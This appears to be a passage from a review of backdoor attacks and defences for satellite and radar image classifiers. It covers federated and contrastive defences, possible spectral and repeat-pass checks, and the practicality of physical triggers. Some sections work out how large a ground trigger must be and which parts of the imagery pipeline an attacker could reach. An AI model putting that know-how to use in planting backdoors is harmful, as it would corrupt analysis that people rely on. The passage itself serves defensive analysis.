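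The team also has to add a classifier, and training it on the poisoned labels would reintroduce the false ones. The classifier can then learn the backdoor if the trigger still changes the features consistently. An attacker can also target contrastive learning directly. *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against such attacks. It detects poisoned samples during training, uses them to fine-tune the model and remove the backdoor, and then continues training on the clean samples.

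*Backdoor defense method in federated learning based on contrastive training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes ContraFL, an earlier related method that goes further by showing the network likely triggers. ContraFL is for federated learning, in which several owners train one network without pooling their images. A central server sends out the current network, each owner trains it on local images and returns the changed weights, and the server combines them.

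In ContraFL, the server first searches the shared network for possible triggers and builds a pool of generators that reproduce them. It sends the pool to the owners, who add the generated triggers to their own images. Contrastive training then breaks up the cluster that triggered images form in the feature space. In the earlier notation, the ideal result is

$$f(x') \approx f(x)$$

which leaves the final layer nothing to connect with the target class.

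ContraFL is a general method that has not been tested on satellite images. Its main weakness on EuroSAT would probably be the search for triggers, because Neural Cleanse and TABOR could not accurately recreate even plain white squares on that dataset. Unlearning sometimes worked with their inaccurate triggers, so contrastive training might too, though probably not reliably. Sending the generators to every owner also gives a malicious participant patterns that may activate someone else's backdoor.

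### Federated training on radar images

Federated learning appeals to organisations that cannot share their images, but it prevents the server from inspecting the training data. One malicious data owner can add a trigger to local tiles and relabel them, then return weights that carry the backdoor into the shared network.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, address this problem for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images from radar echoes. Their defence, NADAFD, takes account of speckle, the grainy noise typical of such images. Speckle multiplies the true brightness, so bright areas vary more than dark ones. The usual model is a Gamma distribution with mean $\mu$ and shape $L$, whose standard deviation is

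$$\sigma = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{L}}$$

With $\mu = 100$ and $L = 4$, the speckle has a standard deviation of 50, so it would hide a trigger that changes a pixel by 20. The same change would be much easier to notice on a smooth surface in an ordinary photograph. Speckle also makes honest owners' weight updates differ, and Hou and colleagues argue that existing federated defences misclassify those differences as attacks.

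Each round of NADAFD has four main steps:

1. The owners train on their local images and send the server their weight updates.
2. The server applies a wavelet transform to the updates and looks for components whose energy differs unusually between owners. These form a mask that is meant to locate the trigger.
3. The server creates training images with simulated speckle and a suspected trigger placed according to the mask. The owners train on these alongside their own images.
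4. The server gives each owner a score $H$ based on how its updates and predictions behave. It ignores owners whose score reaches a cut-off and weights the others by $e^{-\gamma H}$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.

Suppose three honest owners each score 0.1 and a malicious one scores 0.9. If $\gamma = 2$ and the cut-off is 1, each honest owner gets a weight of 0.82 and the malicious owner gets 0.17. The malicious owner's share of the combined network falls from a quarter to about 6%. A cut-off of 0.8 would exclude it.

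The second step is the hardest to justify because the algorithm computes the mask from network weights but applies it to pixels, and a position in a list of weights does not normally correspond to a place in an image. The third step also relies on honest owners, since a malicious owner controls its own training and can ignore the server's images.

Hou and colleagues assume an honest server with a small public or synthetic set of radar images. The attackers control their own data and training but cannot see anyone else's images. Hou and colleagues report that their defence achieves higher clean accuracy and a lower attack success rate (ASR) than existing federated defences on two radar datasets, MSTAR (military vehicles) and OpenSARShip (ships). The abstract gives no figures.

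Other federated learning research on remote sensing focuses on problems other than backdoors. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning of Remote Sensing Image Classification With Dishonest Majority* (2023) considers poisoned model updates that reach the server encrypted. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement* (2026) tests whether an outsider can work out which images an owner used for training. On two scene-classification datasets, these membership inference attacks revealed privacy leaks that accuracy figures alone did not show. Keeping images on the owner's computers therefore does not guarantee their privacy, and it does not protect against backdoors.

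### Information that satellite data could add

NADAFD's model of speckle is the clearest use of sensor physics among these defences. No published backdoor defence appears to check whether an image's bands agree with each other, whether repeat passes agree, or whether objects match their known size on the ground, although each check could help against some triggers.

Agreement between bands is probably the easiest to try. The brightness of a patch of ground in one band usually says something about its brightness in the others. A defender could use clean tiles to learn a formula that predicts band $b$ from the rest, then measure how far each pixel of a new tile departs from it:

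$$r_b = x_b - \Big(c_0 + \sum_{k\neq b} c_k x_k\Big)$$

Here $x_b$ is the pixel's actual brightness in band $b$, and the constants $c$ come from the clean tiles. If the typical error for the red band is 3 brightness levels, a trigger that raises only red by 30 would produce an error about ten times as large. This could catch triggers that alter only some bands, which caused trouble for several general-purpose defences. Roof edges, vehicles and small clouds would also produce large errors, so the false-alarm rate would need testing.

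The check should fail against a blended overlay made from real satellite images. If the tile and the trigger image both follow the formula, so does any weighted average of the two:

$$r_b(x') = (1-\alpha)\,r_b(x) + \alpha\,r_b(\tilde{x})$$

If both errors on the right are small, the error in the poisoned tile is small too. A defender would need another check for such triggers.

Comparing images from repeat satellite passes could provide a defence. If a classifier calls a place "highway" in four images from different dates and "river" in a fifth, someone should check the fifth. Floods and harvests can also cause a mismatch by changing a tile's appearance. The comparison would work against an attacker who can alter the image from only one date, but not against one who can alter every image. UC Merced has just one image of each scene, so testing this defence would require another dataset.

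Repeat passes could also improve contrastive training. A team could use images of the same place on two dates as the two copies, which would teach the network to ignore anything that appears in only one of them. This would work even against an overlay covering the whole tile, which random crops cannot remove, as long as the attacker had not added it to both images. However, the network might also learn to ignore real changes, which users often want to detect.

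A simpler check uses the known ground size of each pixel. A defender could average each block of 2 × 2 pixels in a EuroSAT tile, reducing the resolution from 10 to 20 metres, and classify the result. A wide river or a large forest should keep its label, while a white 2 × 2 trigger would shrink to one pixel or spread more faintly over several. If the label changed, the defender would inspect the tile. Averaging would not remove larger squares or overlays, and it might erase narrow roads, which could change the labels of clean tiles.

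*Achieving Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning Based Overhead Imaging* surveys three defences, one of which checks results against outside information about activity at the location. In its tests on adversarial examples, techniques inspired by biological vision worked best, improving on traditional image augmentation by up to 34.6%. Outside information might still be more useful against a backdoor, because a trigger that makes a network label a factory "forest" does not change the factory's planning records or electricity use.

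## Could the attack be carried out against real imagery systems?

A backdoor attack on a working imagery system is possible, but harder than most laboratory results suggest. The attacker has to interfere with the training and later get the trigger into an image that the trained classifier will process. In the satellite experiments, the researchers did both by editing files. Outside the laboratory, an attacker who can edit the later image may not need a backdoor. Otherwise, the attacker has to put the trigger on the ground, where the sensor will record it.

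### From the sensor to the label

A satellite records an image and sends it to a ground station, whose operators correct it and store it in an archive. A team downloads images from the archive, cuts them into tiles and labels some of the tiles. It then trains a classifier on the labelled tiles, often starting from a downloaded network, or pays a contractor to do so. New images reach the trained classifier by the same route, but nobody labels them by hand.

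| Point of access | What an attacker there could change | Could plant a backdoor? | Could add the trigger later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or ground station | Images before anyone else sees them | Only if the team later trains on them | Yes |
| Archive | Stored images and calibration data | Yes, but usually without control of the labels | Yes, if new images pass through it |
| Labelling | Labels, and sometimes the tiles | Yes | No |
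| Outsourced training | Data, settings and weights | Yes | No |
| Model download | Weights | Yes | No |
| The ground itself | Whatever the sensor can see | Hardly | Yes, if the trigger is a real object |

MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues cyberattacks and defences, lists science archives, simulated scenes and calibration products among the data an attacker could poison in space systems. Operators may then send a model trained on that data to the spacecraft as a routine update.

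The people best placed to plant a backdoor usually have no access to the images that the classifier will later process. A dishonest contractor can build a backdoor into the weights, but someone or something must still put the trigger in front of the sensor or into the image file. Whoever runs the archive may handle both the training images and the new ones, but normally doesn't label them. They would then be limited to attacks that keep the labels correct, which had low success rates in the benchmark tests on photographs.

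### The public record

The published evidence for backdoors in satellite classifiers comes from experiments, and it is unclear whether anyone has planted one in a working system. An absence of known cases would be weak evidence of safety. A good backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images, so the victim may never notice it, and a military or intelligence agency that did notice might not disclose it.

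There is better evidence that an intruder could tamper with images on a satellite. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2023) describes an authorised test on OPS-SAT, a small satellite on which outside teams could try out new software. A team from the aerospace company Thales Alenia Space uploaded a program that looked harmless but contained a weakness, then used that weakness to reach the satellite's control software. It replaced an image from the camera and turned the satellite away from its normal direction. Thales adds that the team could hide selected areas in the images while concealing its activity.

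The test gives little evidence of how easy this would be elsewhere. The team had inside information and could practise on a copy of the satellite, and ESA says that none of its other satellites lets outsiders run software on board. ESA has also closed the route the team used. The test involved no classifier, so it shows only that an attacker might gain access to images at the sensor.

Faked satellite images have already circulated in public. In ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, the geographer Bo Zhao says that images made or altered with AI appeared during recent events involving Iran. Frank Backes, president of an organisation that shares information about threats to space systems, says in the same article that falsified satellite imagery has not become common. These fakes are meant to mislead people, and making them requires no access to a classifier.

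### How big would the trigger be?

Brewer and colleagues' white square is 25 pixels wide, which would be about 7.6 metres on the ground at UC Merced's resolution. A large tarpaulin or a painted roof could be that size. On EuroSAT, where each pixel covers 10 metres, the squares that Islam and colleagues tested would be 20 to 100 metres wide. The largest would cover a hectare, more than a football pitch.

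A real square would also have to be somewhat larger than the digital one, because its edges rarely line up with the sensor's pixels. If a 20-metre square lies half a pixel off in both directions, it fills only one pixel completely. It covers half of each of four neighbours and a quarter of each of four more. To fill a block of $n \times n$ pixels wherever the pixel grid falls, a square lined up with the grid's axes needs sides of

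$$s = (n+1)\,g$$

where $g$ is the width of one pixel on the ground. For the 2 × 2 trigger on EuroSAT, $s$ is 30 metres instead of 20. For the 25-pixel trigger on UC Merced, it is 7.9 metres instead of 7.6, so alignment matters mainly for triggers a few pixels wide.

An attacker on the ground also can't choose where in the tile the object appears, because the victim decides where to cut the tiles. A cut may split the object in two. The digital square was always in the same corner, whereas the network would have to learn to recognise a physical trigger in any position.

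### Why paint can't copy the EuroSAT trigger

A determined attacker could make a trigger of the required size, but matching its values across the spectral bands is harder. Islam and colleagues set the trigger's pixels to the maximum value in all 13 bands, which no painted surface would produce.

One obstacle is the cirrus band, at 1,375 nanometres. Almost no light from the ground reaches the sensor at that wavelength, so even bright white paint would barely register there. Paint that looks white may also be much darker in shortwave infrared.

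Resolution is another obstacle, because only the blue, green, red and near-infrared bands have pixels of 10 metres. Six others have 20-metre pixels, and the remaining three have 60-metre pixels. The stamping formula from the basic attack also describes what happens when an object covers part of a pixel, if the mask value $m$ is the share of the pixel that the object covers. A 20-metre square covers 400 of the 3,600 square metres in a 60-metre pixel, so $m$ is about 0.11. If the ground has a brightness of 0.3 and the square a brightness of 1, the pixel records

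$$0.89 \times 0.3 + 0.11 \times 1 \approx 0.38$$

In the digital attack, the same location would have a value of 1. Even a 100-metre square might not fill a single 60-metre pixel.

None of this rules out a physical trigger. The attacker could train the network on an object as the sensor would record it, bright in some bands and blurred or absent in others, instead of copying the digital square. The sub-band attack suggests that a network can learn a trigger present in only some bands. But both band groups in that attack include at least one 60-metre band, so neither would suit a painted object. How well a realistic trigger would work on EuroSAT is an open question.

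Triggers that cover the whole tile are even less practical on the ground. To reproduce Dräger and colleagues' overlay on a UC Merced tile, an attacker would have to change the brightness of an area 78 metres across by a different amount at each point.

### Physical triggers on faces

Real objects can work very well as triggers when the camera is close. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) used 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, taken with and without seven ordinary objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The researchers chose one object as the trigger, relabelled photographs showing it as a chosen person, mixed these with clean photographs and used the mixed set to adapt pretrained face-recognition networks.

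When the relabelled photographs made up 25% of the training data, attacks on VGG16 succeeded at least 98% of the time with every object except the earrings, which reached only 69%. White tape was less reliable on another network, DenseNet, where it succeeded 81% of the time. A clean network would score about 10% on this measure, because the test includes photographs of the target person.

The earrings failed because people wear them at the edges of the face, and the networks relied mostly on the middle. The success rate rose to 99% when Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, and fell from 99% to 81% when they moved the sunglasses off it. Overhead tiles have no equivalent of a face in the middle, so it is hard to predict which positions would work.

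Wenger and colleagues digitally added sunglasses and bandanas to training photographs, then tested the networks on people wearing real ones. The real objects activated the backdoor about as well as the edited ones. An attacker may therefore not need satellite photographs of a real trigger to poison a dataset.

The physical triggers were also hard to detect. Neural Cleanse flagged 60% of the networks with the dot trigger but none of those with the bandana or either tattoo. STRIP, set to flag 5% of clean images, caught 11% to 41% of the triggered images. Wenger and colleagues explain that real objects tend to fade when STRIP blends two photographs, while a digital pattern with extreme brightness stays visible.

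These success rates are not a reliable guide to attacks on satellite imagery, because the volunteers stood in front of a 12-megapixel phone camera and the objects covered many pixels. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that physical triggers are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Recent attacks compensate by training on more varied images. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug, photographed with different fields of view, as the trigger for an object detector and inserts it into training images at many sizes and positions. Size would be less of a problem for a satellite in a fixed orbit, since an object usually covers about the same number of pixels on each pass, but haze, shadows and seasons would still change the object's appearance.

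### Physical triggers seen from above

Lanier and colleagues' rooftop attack comes closest to a physical trigger in satellite images, but they only simulated it and never placed a real object on a roof. They used software to find the roofs in images of Shanghai with 30-centimetre pixels, kept each test patch within the outline of one building, and limited how much of the roof it could cover.

The classifier, a pretrained ResNet-152, had a baseline accuracy of 93%, and even the most successful attack lowered it only to about 83% on patched images. In five of the eight combinations of poisoning rate and patch method, the poisoned networks were more accurate on patched images than on clean ones, which makes the attack look weaker still.

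This is weak evidence that physical triggers fail from above, because the correct labels did little to make the network learn the patch. A fairer test of physical triggers would use false labels and a single fixed object, then photograph that object from the air.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) tested real objects outdoors, but with adversarial examples rather than backdoors. The team, from the US research organisation RAND, printed colourful patches designed to stop a detector from finding a Jeep, attached some to the vehicle and filmed it from a drone. Digital versions had reduced detection to nearly zero on all three detectors tested. The printed patches stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. The team estimates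 that an attacker would need patches at least the size of football fields at realistic surveillance distances.

A backdoor trigger should be easier to use than the RAND patches, which needed a detailed pattern to exploit weaknesses the detectors already had. A backdoor attacker chooses the pattern and trains the network to respond to it, so a plain white square is enough, and the sensor only has to record a few bright pixels.

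Size is even less of a problem in radar images. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a metal corner reflector one foot wide can appear as a bright spot large enough to hide nearby objects. In a simulation, reflectors placed on military vehicles lowered a detector's score for finding and identifying them from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56%. The team tested reflectors as camouflage and did not train a network to treat one as a trigger, but the result shows that a small, cheap object can leave a strong mark in a radar image.

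### If the attacker can edit the image

Most of the satellite experiments assume that the attacker can change files both before training and when the classifier is in use. Wenger and colleagues call this access to the image-processing system a "rather strong assumption". *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of attacks on object detectors, also treats the need to edit images as a weakness of digital triggers.

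If an attacker must already be able to edit the imagery, there is less reason to worry about backdoors in particular. Suppose an intruder wants a classifier to label a tile showing a new factory as "forest". A backdoor would let the intruder do this by adding a small square to the tile, but pasting real forest over the factory would fool any classifier without a backdoor, and perhaps a human analyst too. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker inside the network could also launch attacks more destructive than adversarial examples.

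A backdoor still has some advantages for such an intruder. Changing a few pixels takes less work than faking a convincing landscape, especially in 13 bands, and a trigger in a band that people rarely view may escape a visual check. But a digital signature on the original file would reveal either kind of edit if the intruder made it after the operator signed the file. The intruder could also use adversarial examples, such as Bai and colleagues' patterns, without access to the training data, although those patterns weren't designed to produce a particular label.

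Some attackers could edit images without breaking into a system. For example, a company might send its own aerial photographs to a regulator whose software checks them for building work, and it could add a trigger to the files first. It would still need a backdoor in the regulator's classifier, and it could submit an old photograph instead. The backdoor would help mainly if inspectors compared some of the photographs with the site, because a current photograph with a small mark in one corner would still match what they saw, while an old one might not.

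### What security analysts argued in 2026

Security analysts have presented poisoned data as a serious military risk, based mostly on laboratory attacks and the spread of AI. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), in the May issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, discusses threats to AI analysis of satellite images. The backdoor research it cites is laboratory work by Brewer's and Dräger's teams and by Vaidyanathan and Danet. It also cites a 2023 news report of electromagnetic interference over Crimea, a real event that didn't involve a poisoned classifier.

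*An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025) warns that AI could make satellite monitoring for arms control less accurate and less secure. It names data poisoning as one of four threats, along with fooling a finished model, extracting information about its data and copying the model. Its proposed defences include controls on access to data and models, better monitoring and plans for when something goes wrong. Experiments support the warning by showing that poisoning can work, but they don't establish how likely an attack on a treaty-monitoring system is.

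In *The Data Is the Target*, published in November on the legal and security website *Lawfare*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that growing reliance on AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. They point out that the US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks including targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting systems that support military decisions. These examples are evidence that a successful attack could have serious consequences, but not that anyone has corrupted the data. An attack on such a system could also take many forms besides a backdoor.

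INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, had reached a similar judgement in July, calling data poisoning a "major strategic vulnerability". It argues that governments and armies depend on data and models they don't fully control, and that users may never see the original manipulation. This applies well to a team that downloads a pretrained satellite network, though INSS is writing about AI in general. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* is more relevant to satellite images, giving a hypothetical example of a reconnaissance classifier that misreads a battlefield after training on contaminated terrain data.

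### Would a decoy be easier?

An army that wants to hide a vehicle can cover it, move it indoors or put a dummy somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than attacks designed to fool AI. They were considering adversarial examples, but their reasoning applies at least as strongly to backdoors, which also require access to the victim's data or model. A camouflage net can fool people as well as software, and it keeps working if the victim changes classifiers, whereas a backdoor may disappear when the victim retrains or replaces the network.

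Equipment for deception simpler than a backdoor is already on sale. Defense One (2025) reports that the Chinese company Chengdu M&S Electronics lists devices that generate false radar targets and also offers radar decoys. This shows that suppliers expect buyers for such equipment, but it doesn't show that the equipment defeats AI analysis. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later research, so their report doesn't compare the cost of a decoy with that of a backdoor.

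The case for decoys is weaker when the attacker wants to hide many sites at once, because each factory needs its own camouflage, while one backdoor could work wherever the trigger appears. In the RAND team's scenario, analysts can look at only a small share of the images, so software selects the ones that seem to show a target for them to review. If a backdoor makes the software miss the target, no analyst sees the image, whereas the software will pass a decoy to an analyst, who may recognise it as a fake.

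Combining sensors would make a backdoor less useful in that scenario. An attacker who compromised the classifier for ordinary images would still have to deal with radar and intercepted signals, and the team recommends comparing all three. Civilian mapping projects often have fewer sources to compare. A backdoor would be more likely to go unnoticed in a land-use map built from Sentinel-2 images alone, with one downloaded network and few human checks, though the attacker might have less to gain.
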